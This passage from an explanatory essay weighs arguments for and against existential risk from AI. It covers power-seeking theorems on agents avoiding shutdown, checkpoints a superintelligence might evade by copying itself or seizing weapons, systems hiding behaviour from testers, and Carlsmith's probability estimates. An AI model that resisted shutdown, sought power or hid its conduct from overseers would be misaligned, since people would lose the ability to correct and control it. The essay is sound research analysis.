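This reply answers the objection that the argument is not a proof, but even a 10% probability needs support. Goal Realization provides little, because it is equally true of Thorstad, and the chance that he will rob a bank is far below 10%. Most of the support has to come from claims about the goals that future systems will actually have. Bales and colleagues similarly point out that developers' intentions and training methods will restrict those goals, so what would be useful for goals in general matters little. They make the same criticism of the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, a sceptic whose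 negative results assume that a system's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires.

### Sceptical arguments under the same test

Arguments for dismissing the danger also leave premises out, and they have had less scrutiny because most of them appear in interviews and opinion pieces. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed three of them. What they call the argument from human frailty starts from the thought that AI is dangerous only in combination with ordinary human failings. Designers may be careless about training data, for example, users may trust a system too much, and regulators may serve their own interests. In slightly compressed form, it runs:

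1. AI poses an existential risk only if there is human frailty.
2. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. So people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
4. People have good reasons to reduce those frailties anyway.
5. If lines 3 and 4 are true, there is little need to devote significant resources to scenarios of superintelligence or AI takeover.
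6. So there is little need to devote significant resources to those scenarios.

The argument is valid. Swoboda and colleagues accept premise 4, and note that fields such as technology ethics already work on such failings. They doubt premise 1, because a disaster might happen without anyone behaving badly. For instance, several research groups could each publish a harmless result, and the results could be dangerous in combination. A defender could reply that combining results without checking them is itself a frailty. But if every harmful outcome counts as evidence of frailty, premise 1 is true by definition and gives no information about AI.

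Premise 2 has a problem too. A necessary condition is useful for prevention only if people can change it. House fires need oxygen, but no one prevents them by removing the oxygen. Swoboda and colleagues cite researchers who think people lack the mental capacity to monitor very advanced AI. They add that leading experts disagree so widely about the danger that some of them must be badly wrong, which gives little reason to expect that people will overcome their failings in time.

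Premise 5 is the weakest. Working out which frailties matter most may require studying takeover scenarios, and the argument includes no reason why people cannot work on both. Premise 5 is also too strong for what comes before it. According to line 3, people can *reduce* the risk, perhaps from 10% to 8%. Concluding that hardly any other work is needed would require showing that people can make the risk negligible. The argument from power-seeking has a similar gap between wanting some power and wanting enough to disempower everyone.

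According to the checkpoints argument, humanity would have several chances to stop a dangerous superintelligence. People could choose not to build it, keep control of the resources it needs, avoid automating the whole economy, deny it access to weapons of mass destruction, or turn it off. The psychologist Steven Pinker gave a short version when he said that the way to deal with a malevolent, tamper-proof computer is not to build one.

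Swoboda and colleagues think that every checkpoint after the first comes too late. By definition, a superintelligence would be better than people at persuasion, hacking and planning, so it could get resources or weapons without permission and could copy itself before anyone turned it off. This objection is much weaker for systems only slightly better than people. The first checkpoint works only if people can tell that they are about to build something dangerous and can agree not to build it. Swoboda and colleagues doubt both, partly because no leading AI company joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for in 2023. That refusal is only weak evidence of what companies would do after a serious accident.

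Even if every checkpoint worked, the argument would show only that people *can* prevent a catastrophe. Anyone who wants to conclude that the risk is low also needs the premise that people probably *will* prevent one.

According to the distraction argument, talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future systems. The argument's other premise is that these effects distract people from the harm AI already does. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that talk of existential risk caused the growth in investment. They think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry. They answer the claim about politicians by citing California's governor, who signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed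 one aimed at catastrophic risk. One governor's decisions don't prove much, and Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some distraction.

Even a sound version of this argument would have no bearing on whether AI is likely to cause a catastrophe. Its conclusion is about the effects of discussing the risk, and people can discuss a real danger in a way that does harm.

### When the conclusion is hard to believe

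Sometimes each premise looks plausible, the argument is valid, and the conclusion still seems absurd. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, give an argument of this kind against making AI safer. They imagine a climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks a bystander for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not prevent the fall, so giving it to her turns a few broken bones into a likely death. The version about AI has four premises:

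1. A safety failure will certainly happen.
2. The more powerful one expects AI to be at its first failure, the worse one expects the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People should not do something if they expect things to go worse as a result.

It follows that people should not adopt AI safety measures. "Failure" here means an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. The argument does not apply to every safety measure. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, does not obviously make them more dangerous later.

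In a valid argument, the doubt about the conclusion (one minus its credence) can be no greater than the doubts about the premises added together. If someone gives each of the four premises a credence of 0.8, the doubts are 0.2 each and add up to 0.8, so their credence in the conclusion can be as low as 0.2 but no lower. To give the conclusion a credence of only 0.05, they need doubts that add up to at least 0.95, so they must lower their credence in at least one premise below 0.8.

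Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne consider three kinds of reply. *Optimists* reject premise 1 because they think safety can improve faster than danger grows. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a failure now would do 10 units of damage and a later one 15. A safety measure that only delays the failure makes things worse. But if it also gives a 50% chance that no failure ever happens, the expected damage falls to 7.5. The argument therefore depends heavily on the word "certainly". But if the later failure would do 150 units of damage, its probability has to fall below about 7% for the measure to help. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne doubt that safety can improve enough, because it depends on fallible people and devices and because precise control is harder than destruction.

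*Mitigators* reject premise 2. They would put a net under the climber, so that a higher fall need not be a worse one. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne reply that damage is harder to undo than to cause, and that measures to limit it may also delay failures until AI is more powerful. But they concede that some measures both prevent and soften failures. Handles fixed to the cliff, which they accept could be a great idea, would make a fall less likely and give the climber something to grab on the way down.

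*Holists* say people should consider everything that happens, not just the first failure. In one example, a terrorist plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and only the village can still escape. If it does, the first attack kills 30,000 people instead of 2,000. But the total number of deaths falls from 432,000 to 430,000, so the village is clearly worth saving.

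Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne say that holists challenge premise 3, but the village example challenges premise 2. Saving the village makes the first attack bigger, as premise 3 implies, but it doesn't follow that the world is worse overall. A reader can catch a mistake like this when the premises are numbered.

They answer that the future of AI is less settled than the terrorist's plans. An early disaster might lead people to take precautions that prevent later ones, and safety measures might attract funding that makes the worst disaster happen sooner. They also agree that the overall effect is complicated, which is a much weaker claim than the original conclusion. Premise 1 is too strong if it is stated as a certainty, and premise 2 fails in some cases, so the argument does not show that people should stop making AI safer. It does give them a reason to ask whether a particular safety measure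 would lead developers to build something more dangerous.

### Limits of reconstruction

A reconstruction depends on its writer's choices, and critics have an incentive to choose a version that is easy to refute. Swoboda and colleagues acknowledge that they assembled their three arguments from public statements, and that the people they cite may not accept all the premises. They cite Geoffrey Hinton for the human-frailty argument, for example, though he left Google so that he could warn people about AI. They also gave that argument an ambitious conclusion. A sceptic could instead claim only that an extra pound spent on ordinary human failings reduces existential risk more than an extra pound spent on takeover scenarios. Their objections to premise 5 would not refute that claim, although the sceptic would still have to compare the two kinds of spending.

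Thorstad also changes the argument he criticises. Carlsmith states each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, but Thorstad drops this assumption, as he says in a footnote. Thorstad's main objection doesn't depend on this change, because Carlsmith has to explain why misaligned systems would seek so much power either way. But the change would matter to anyone assigning probabilities to the premises.

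Refuting an argument also leaves open whether its conclusion is true, as with the three-line argument about losing control. Thorstad claims only that the leading arguments fail to establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Even if Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is false, people might give AI systems great power because the systems are useful, or someone might deliberately build a system that seeks power. Bales and colleagues mention both possibilities, and neither depends on instrumental convergence. Likewise, the failure of the three sceptical arguments does not show that the risk is high.

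When an argument for a claim fails, people should go back to whatever they would have believed without it, and they differ about what that is. Thorstad thinks governments and donors need a strong argument to justify the attention they give to existential risk from AI. Carlsmith starts from the idea that people are building something like a second advanced species, which they do not understand and may not be able to control. On that view, there would still be reason to worry if any one detailed argument for the risk failed.

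## Supporting a premise with a mathematical model

Some researchers have tried to prove parts of the case for AI risk mathematically. They replace the ordinary words in a premise with defined mathematical objects, then derive the premise as a theorem about those objects. Even if the proof is correct, people can still dispute whether the objects match what the words meant in the original argument.

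The best-known attempt concerns the claim that intelligent agents tend to seek power. Critics, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, had suggested that this worry comes from imagining that machines have human-like instincts. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to derive power-seeking without assuming such instincts.

### From words to definitions

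The model is a Markov decision process, the standard framework for reinforcement learning, in which AI systems learn from rewards. It has a finite number of states. In each state the agent chooses an action, which takes it to a next state, sometimes partly by chance. Every state has a reward, a number the agent collects each time it is there. Later rewards count for less, because the agent multiplies them by a discount rate γ (between 0 and 1) for every step it has to wait. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 on the next step is worth 0.9 now, and a reward of 1 on every step forever, starting now, is worth 10.

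A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy earns a higher discounted total. Turner and colleagues let optimal policies stand for "highly intelligent agents", and reward functions (assignments of rewards to states) stand for goals. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

- V\*(s, γ) is the highest discounted total the agent can earn starting from state s, so it measures how well the agent could do at one particular goal.
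- R(s) is the reward for being in s already. The formula subtracts it because the agent has no control over where it starts.
- E takes the average over many reward functions, because power is supposed to help with many goals.
- (1 − γ) / γ puts the result on the scale of a single reward. Without it, the total would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

### Two rooms and a shutdown state

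Turner and colleagues illustrate the definition with an environment of eight states. From the starting state, the agent can shut down, enter the left room or enter the right room, and it can never return to the start. Shutdown is permanent. Each room has an entrance leading to an upper and a lower state. In the right room, the agent can stay in either of these or move between them. In the left room, it can stay in the lower state but must return there immediately after visiting the upper one.

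Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. After shutdown the agent gets the same reward forever, which is 1/2 on average, so its power is 1/2. In the upper or lower state of the right room, it can settle in whichever of the two has the higher reward, which is 2/3 on average, so its power is 2/3. Its power in the lower left state is between these, about 0.59 if γ is 0.9, because it can visit the upper state only every other step.

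These figures depend on how the rewards are drawn. If shutdown always had the only reward, it would be the most powerful state. Turner and colleagues therefore wanted a result that did not depend on any one distribution of rewards.

### What "most reward functions" means

They start with any reward function and consider every way of rearranging its rewards among the states. For example, a function that gives 1 to a single state and 0 to the other seven has eight arrangements, one for each state that could get the 1. If the 1 is on shutdown, the agent should shut down. If it is on one of the three states on the left, the agent should go left, and if it is on one of the three on the right, it should go right. If it is on the start, the choice makes no difference, because the agent cannot return there. So entering a room is best in six of the eight arrangements, and shutting down is best in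 one.

Left and right tie in this example, but other rewards can make right better. If the upper left state has a reward of 3, one of the two lasting states on the right has a reward of 2, and every other state has 0, a patient agent goes right. On the left it would collect the 3 only every other step, for an average of 1.5 per step. It still goes right if the 3 and the 2 are swapped.

At least as many arrangements of the rewards favour going right as favour going left. The right room contains a copy of everything the agent can do in the left room, plus the option of staying in the upper state. So whenever an arrangement makes left better, swapping the rewards of the matching states makes right better. Each arrangement that favours left can therefore be paired with a different one that favours right. Turner and colleagues prove this for any two actions that lead to separate regions, if one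 region contains a copy of the other's options. For every reward function and every discount rate, at least as many arrangements favour the action that leads to the larger region.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" also proves a result for agents that maximise their average reward in the long run. If there are at least three states in which such an agent could stay forever, it tends not to end up in any particular one of them. Shutdown is one such state, and an agent that enters it cannot reach the others, so these agents tend to avoid it. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it better to avoid the ghosts than to die at once, even though most of them don't resemble the game's real score.

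The link between power and optimality does not hold by definition. Turner and colleagues describe another environment in which one action leads to more power than its alternative (3/4 against 2/3) but is optimal for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions, because it is a detour for the rest.

The theorems show that an agent with no survival instinct can still have a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can do more if it keeps running. The worry therefore doesn't depend on imagining machines as people. The theorems don't establish whether real AI systems would avoid shutdown.

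### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad first objects that the theorems support the wrong premise. The argument from power-seeking depends on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that many agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. The theorems are about avoiding shutdown, which would help explain why people could not stop a system already trying to disempower them, but not why it would try. Turner and colleagues also define power so broadly that an agent that wants to save the whales has more of it if it is well placed to save them.

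One could fill the gap by arguing that an agent will take resources from people to keep its options open. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies will tend to do this when γ is close to 1. They also say that nobody yet formally understands whether, when or why power-seeking agents would disempower others. Their two-room environment contains no people, so studying it could not answer this question.

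In his second objection, Thorstad replaces the shutdown state in the rooms example with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around freely but never leave. Each state is a harmless activity, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of both rooms, so the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Suppose Dreamland has 1,000 states, and all rewards are independent random numbers from the same range. The rooms have only four states that an agent could keep visiting, so the chance that the best state is in Dreamland is 1,000/1,004, or more than 99%.

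Defenders of the theorem could accept this result, but then people could deal with the danger by giving AI systems a Dreamland to go to. Or they could reply that a clever agent would see that the states in Dreamland are all much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad has some sympathy with that reply, but points out that it undermines the original count, which treated every state as a separate place where a high reward could occur. I think this is a serious problem.

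A count of states is informative only if the modeller has divided the world to match what the agent cares about, which requires an assumption about the agent's goals. The theorem was attractive because it seemed to need no such assumption.

Thorstad's third objection is that rearranged rewards reveal little about how a real agent will behave. An agent that gives 3 to shutdown, 2 to each of the upper and lower states on the left, 1 to each of those on the right, and 0 to the rest will shut down. Swapping the rewards for shutdown and the lower left state would make it go left instead. These rewards have 1,680 distinct arrangements, and for an agent that maximises its long-run average reward, shutdown is the single best choice in only 321 of them, or about 19%. But the other arrangements don't affect what the agent does, because it acts only on the rewards it has.

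The count matters only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of those other arrangements. Thorstad compares this to his own choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. Swapping the values he places on these outcomes would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he nearly became one. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more arrangements that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit a crime. Training shapes an AI system's goals, much as his upbringing shaped his values.

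Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function and that some arrangements may be more likely than others. They also warn that their theorems cover only optimal policies in finite models, whereas trained systems are rarely optimal and often cannot observe everything relevant. They say they have not proved that superintelligent AI would seek power.

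### Extending the result to trained agents

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) later relaxed some of these limits by showing that the agent does not have to be optimal. It is enough for its decision-making to be "retargetable", which roughly means that changing which outcomes have high rewards changes what it chooses.

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) used that result to study trained agents. They consider only the goals for which the agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal, and there can be several. In the video game CoinRun, for example, an agent learned to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level. Its behaviour fitted both the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it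 and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then suppose that the agent enters a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. Their proof has three steps:

1. The agent never visited the new states in training, so rearranging their rewards gives another goal that fits its training equally well.
2. Suppose shutdown is best under one such goal. The agent collects the shutdown reward only once, but it could collect the reward of some other states again and again. Shutdown must therefore have a higher reward than any of those states.
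3. Swap the shutdown reward with that of one of those states. The agent can now collect the higher reward repeatedly, so it avoids shutdown.

If there are n states that the agent could revisit often enough, each goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour avoiding it. Leaving ties aside, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals therefore favour avoiding shutdown. With nine such states, that is at least 90%.

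This only partly answers Thorstad's third objection. The goals now have to fit the training, but Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent is equally likely to learn any goal that does. They list this among their simplifications, along with the assumptions that the agent learns a goal at all, that no reward is negative, that γ is high, and that the agent cannot get back from the new situation to any state it saw in training. CoinRun itself gives a reason to doubt that all these goals are equally likely. The agent learned an unintended goal, but it was a simple one that carried over from training, not a set of random rewards in states it had never visited. Predicting whether a system will resist shutdown would require knowing how training generalises, which the theorem does not cover.

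### Random desires and weaker conclusions

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* reaches a more sceptical result from a similar starting point. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and uses decision theory to work out what it would probably choose. In a one-off choice between two options, such as seizing resources or leaving them alone, the agent is equally likely to prefer either, so random desires give no reason to expect it to seize them.

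But Gallow does find three biases. One is that, when there are more than two options, the agent is somewhat more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance. An option with many possible outcomes tends to have a middling value, because the good and bad outcomes average out. An option with a certain outcome is more likely to be the best available, and also more likely to be the worst. Another bias is that the agent tends to keep its current desires, because new ones might lead it to make later choices it doesn't want now.

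The remaining bias is towards options that allow more choices later. Suppose an agent sees ten prizes, one a day, and can take one or wait for the next. If it cares only about which prize it gets, there is a 90% chance that it waits on the first day, because the first prize is its favourite only one time in ten. This is close to what Turner and colleagues found, but Gallow denies that it amounts to a drive for survival. Suppose the agent can either take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. All else being equal, an agent with random desires tends to play, because playing can lead to more choices.

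It is also unclear whether wiping out humanity would give an agent more choices, since other agents create many of the decisions it faces. And even if a bias makes an action more likely, the action can still be improbable. For example, a person asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either. Gallow concludes that these biases give at best weak support to the view that catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligence.

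Bales and colleagues object to assuming random desires, and their objection applies to both sides. If training shapes what AI systems want, Gallow's even odds are no more reliable a guide to real systems than the counts that favour avoiding shutdown. Gallow grants random desires only for the sake of argument, and calls for empirical work on the desires future systems are likely to have.

Tarsney used a more general model, which does not assume that an agent's goal is a sum of rewards over time. He found some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but its predictive use is limited because we often can't tell which of two options offers more power without knowing something about what the agent wants. The claim is more predictive in the most dangerous cases, where an agent has a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, because an agent that could bring about almost any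 outcome is well placed whatever it wants. Whether any AI system will get such a chance is an empirical question.

### What a model must contain

All these models leave out a great deal, but that alone is not an objection to them. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) uses the example of a rocket to explain which omissions matter. Alice says her rocket will land on the Moon. Bob says it will miss because it is pointing at where the Moon is now, the Moon will move, and the rocket is too slow to arrive before it does.

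A model can be inaccurate in many ways and still help to settle this, but it has to represent the rocket's direction, the Moon's movement and the journey time. If the Moon stands still in the model, a successful landing is no evidence against Bob, because the Moon's movement is what he is worried about. Even a model that meets these conditions could fail, for example because it omits the Moon's diameter.

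Kovarik and colleagues apply the same test to an argument that almost any goal, if an AI system pursued it to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They take no position on whether this is true. For each premise, they identify something that a model must contain:

| Premise | What a model must contain |
|---|---|
| Attempts to specify human values will be imperfect | Things people care about, such as happiness, that are not just basic labels in the model |
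| A badly specified goal gives an agent reasons to disrupt its environment | An environment that the agent can change or dismantle almost anywhere |
| Extreme disruption would kill everyone | Outcomes that represent human extinction |
| A powerful enough agent can get around restrictions | At least one way around them, such as people it can influence, copies of itself, physical restrictions it can break, or possibilities its designer did not foresee |

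They add that the modeller must at least have tried to represent reality accurately. For a rigorous theoretical answer, experts must also be able to find the agent's near-optimal strategies and prove that they are near-optimal.

The two-room model is easy to solve, but it fails the test for the extinction argument because it contains no people who could die and nothing to dismantle. It still bears on the narrower claim that an agent needs a survival instinct to have a reason to avoid shutdown, since that claim depends only on rewards and options, which the model includes. The real world contains everything the extinction argument mentions, but nobody can solve it mathematically.

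Kovarik and colleagues suspect that this trade-off is hard to escape, because each condition seems to make a model more complex. A model that met them all might be too complicated to analyse rigorously, while experiments might require building the systems that people are worried about. The danger, if real, could then be "invisible" to current scientific methods. They do not prove this, and they leave open the possibility of splitting the question into independent sub-problems that simpler models could handle. It would be difficult, however, to show that the sub-problems are independent. For instance, whether a system resists shutdown may depend on both the goals it learned in training and its predictions of how people will respond.

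## Splitting a conclusion into steps and multiplying their probabilities

Estimating a probability by splitting it into parts does not require the parts to be independent. Each part's probability only has to take the earlier parts into account. For four claims, the chain rule of probability is:

P(A and B and C and D) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B) × P(D | A and B and C)

The vertical bar means "given". The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability, P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A). Multiplying both sides by P(A) gives the rule for two claims, and repeating the step extends it to any number of claims. If the claims are independent, the conditions don't change the probabilities and can be dropped.

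### Carlsmith's six premises

In April 2021, Carlsmith used this rule to estimate the probability that power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070. Each credence below is conditional on all the earlier premises being true.

| Premise | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
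| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended ways, with a high impact (say, over $1 trillion of damage in total) | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
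| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 65% in premise 1 is Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress, informed by research at Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker where he worked. He does not argue for it, and he invites readers to substitute their own. He gives premise 2 a probability of 80% because many of the jobs people want AI to do seem to need planning and an understanding of the wider world. The other 20% mostly covers the possibility that collections of specialised systems could do those jobs instead.

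Carlsmith gives premise 3 only 40%, even though he expects it to be very difficult to build a useful system that would never seek power, whatever the circumstances. Developers just need a system that behaves well in the circumstances it will actually encounter, and training hard against any power-seeking they can observe might achieve much of this. The premise also requires the dangerous systems to look attractive to deploy. Testing should expose many of them, and the threat of lawsuits or a public backlash should deter companies from deploying others, unless the systems successfully hide what they would do.

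Carlsmith thinks premise 4 is much more likely if premises 2 and 3 are true, because the less responsible developers will be tempted to use such systems and others will feel pressure to keep up. He goes no higher than 65% because he expects smaller incidents to come first and people to learn from them, and because companies have strong reasons to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes. For premise 5, he points out that a trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and that damage on this scale is far less severe than disempowering everyone. He says he has not thought much about premise 6.

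Carlsmith's 40% for premise 5 is the probability that AI disempowers humanity if AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage while seeking power. In 2021, he put the overall probability that AI systems would do that damage and then disempower humanity by 2070 at about 5%.

As in the two-premise example about losing control, the product is a lower bound. Someone might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, even without a strong incentive, or deploy a dangerous one by accident. A system that doesn't meet the APS definition might also seek power. Carlsmith would add perhaps a percentage point or two for cases like these. He leaves out catastrophes in which AI gives power to the wrong people, and those in which misaligned systems do fatal harm without seeking power.

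### How stable the number is

Carlsmith worried that the number of premises might affect the answer, so he tried a version with three. He gave probabilities of 65% that APS systems become feasible, 35% that they are difficult to align, and 20% that they disempower people on a catastrophic scale. The product is again about 5%. He also rewrote both versions as arguments that things will go well, and got about 95%.

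In the six-premise version, premises 2 and 3 have a combined probability of 32%, compared with 35% in the three-premise version, and premises 4 to 6 have 25%, compared with 20%. These differences largely cancel. But the comparison is a weak test, because Carlsmith already knew his first answer. He says he had got used to thinking in terms of the six premises and that the exercise probably does little to remove bias. Giving the two versions to different groups of people would be more informative.

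Small changes to the credences have large effects on the product. If every credence were ten percentage points lower, the product would be 1.6%. If each were ten points higher, with premise 6 capped at 100%, it would be 12.7%, nearly eight times as much. Carlsmith's low and high figures give products between about 1% and 40%. He reports that his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he has in mind.

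He had two more general doubts. The argument describes a very specific way for the future to go, and he thinks such visions are generally wrong, often for reasons nobody discussed. He had also talked about the subject mostly with people who already worried about it. He tried to allow for both doubts in his credences but couldn't say exactly how.

When Carlsmith raised his total above 10% in May 2022, he did not give new figures for the six premises, so readers cannot tell which had changed. Changing two would have been enough, since raising premise 1 to 90% and premise 3 to 60%, for instance, gives 10.7%. Carlsmith later wrote a shorter version of the report for *Essays on Longtermism*, a volume edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025). His 2023 announcement, *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, quotes its conclusion, which again puts the risk at greater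 than 10%, but within his lifetime rather than by 2070. The six credences from 2021 are therefore best read as a record of one careful person's views before ChatGPT existed.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015, the election forecaster Nate Silver listed "six stages of doom" that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. According to *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (van Gelder, 2016), Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, which multiplies out to about 2%. A month later, his estimate was about 5% (New America, *Democracy's Revenge*). Trump won the nomination, and Silver admitted that "we basically got the Republican race wrong" (Business Insider, *NATE SILVER*).

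Yudkowsky used this forecast to illustrate what he called the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone makes an event look improbable by listing many stages and multiplying moderate probabilities. He described three errors that usually contribute to it:

1. *People do not condition properly.* They multiply the probability that each stage seems to have today, when they should imagine that all the earlier stages have already happened. Even people who know this tend to change their minds too little, because imagining a surprise is less persuasive than seeing one.
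2. *People overlook alternatives.* There may be several ways to reach a stage, so some of the listed conditions are not necessary.
3. *People prefer middling probabilities.* If they hesitate to give any stage more than 80% or 90%, a long enough list will make almost anything look unlikely. A motivated sceptic will be tempted to make the list longer.

Yudkowsky thought the first error was probably Silver's. A candidate who has survived five stages is much stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance at the sixth should be well above 50%. If Trump's chances at the six stages had been, hypothetically, 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95%, his chance of the nomination would have been about 14%. That is seven times Silver's estimate, even with the first stage still at 50%.

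Silver's forecast gave Trump the same odds at the last stage as at the first, which would make sense only if surviving five stages provided almost no evidence of how Republicans felt about him. This is stronger evidence against the forecast than Trump's victory. The victory does not prove that Silver made this mistake, since events with a 2% chance happen about one time in fifty.

The third error can be large even if each mistake is small. Suppose an event needs ten stages, each with a true conditional probability of 95%, so the event has a 60% chance of happening. A cautious forecaster who estimates 85% for each stage gets 20%, a third of the correct figure, even though none of the ten estimates looks unreasonable.

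### Is it a fallacy?

Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid by the chain rule, so if the answer is wrong, either some of the probabilities are wrong or someone has treated the probability of one route as the probability of the whole event. The three errors Yudkowsky describes are all of these kinds. To show that an estimate is an example of the fallacy, a critic has to identify a stage with the wrong probability or a missing route, not just point out how many stages there are.

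Yudkowsky's other example was the programmer Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that someone frozen after death could one day be revived. Yudkowsky called it an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that his probabilities were conditional, as he had explained in a footnote. For example, he had given a low probability to simulating a revived person being too expensive, because a society that had got that far would probably have very cheap computers. He had also looked for other routes to revival and found none that added much to the probability. He was not a motivated sceptic either, since he wanted cryonics to work and had chosen, before making the estimate, a probability above which he would sign up.

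Kaufman accepted part of the criticism. His first version included so many categories of "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure, which he thought was too high and later corrected. He also agreed that it is hard to imagine that several surprising things have happened and to reason as if one had actually learned that they had.

Kaufman still thinks the method helps in general. Businesses use it to predict sales by estimating how many people will click on an advertisement, how many of those will put something in a basket, and how many of those will pay. He says this works much better than guessing the final figure directly. But a business can measure each of these rates on thousands of customers, and the rates are already conditional because only people who clicked reach the basket. No one has comparable data for Carlsmith's premises. The example shows that multiplication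 works well with good inputs, but not whether splitting produces good inputs when people have to rely on judgment.

Carlsmith gives a different reason for splitting. An argument with very few premises, or a single overall guess, can hide how many things all have to go wrong, and some events do need many conditions. If splitting introduces a bias, the alternatives aren't necessarily less biased.

A more recent dispute shows how hard it is to tell whether someone has committed the fallacy. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and estimated the risk from misaligned AI in five stages. The blogger gave these probabilities to the ways in which humanity might escape, each on the assumption that the earlier ones had failed:

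- People never build superintelligent agents (10%).
- The usual training methods align them (70%).
- More sophisticated methods align them (70%).
- People catch a dangerous system in time and shut it down (60%).
- The systems are unable to defeat humanity (20%).

Catastrophe requires all five to fail, so its probability is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. The blogger considered this risk outrageously high. He expected to be accused of the multiple-stage fallacy, and answered that he had conditioned on the earlier failures. He thought his case differed from Silver's because reaching the later stages would not make the remaining ones nearly certain to fail. For instance, if ordinary training failed, people might still solve alignment with better methods.

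Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, replied that the estimate commits all three errors. He especially disliked that the blogger took an "outside view" of each step, judging it by how uncertain such claims usually are. Harms argued that a forecaster who has already imagined a very particular world should use its specific features. He showed that splitting can also exaggerate risk. If someone asks separately about each of the next hundred years, and a 99% chance of surviving superintelligent AI sounds about right for a year like 2093, they end up with a 63% chance that it kills everyone within the century.

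He also lists routes that the five stages leave out. One hostile system might do enormous damage even if nearly all the others were aligned, or people might gradually lose power because they could not compete. The blogger had estimated misuse of AI by people separately, at 8%, and did not include it in the 2.6%.

Harms is right that calling a probability conditional does not ensure that it has been adjusted enough for the condition. The second and third stages are the clearest example. If the usual training methods failed to align superintelligent systems, that would be evidence that alignment is hard, and should lower our confidence in more sophisticated methods. Yet the blogger gives both stages 70%. If the figure for the third stage were 40%, the total would double to 5.2%. The blogger could answer that he had already made this adjustment, and would otherwise have given sophisticated methods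 90%. His published figures don't show whether he did, because they include only the conditional probability and not the one he started from.

### When premises share a cause

Premises often depend on the same underlying fact, and this can have a surprisingly large effect on the probability of the conclusion. Suppose an argument for catastrophe has five premises, all more likely if alignment is hard. For simplicity, suppose alignment is either hard or easy, with equal odds. In either case the premises are independent of each other, and each has a probability of 0.95 if alignment is hard and 0.3 if it is easy. These figures are invented.

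Taken by itself, each premise has a probability of (0.95 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.625. Someone who treats the five as independent would calculate 0.625⁵, which is just under 10%. The correct answer considers the two cases separately:

(0.5 × 0.95⁵) + (0.5 × 0.3⁵) = 0.387 + 0.001 = 0.388

The true probability is about 39%, four times as high. The premises are independent *within* each case, but anyone who does not know which case is real learns something from every premise that turns out to be true:

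| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Probability that alignment is hard once this premise is known to be true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.94 | More than 0.99 |

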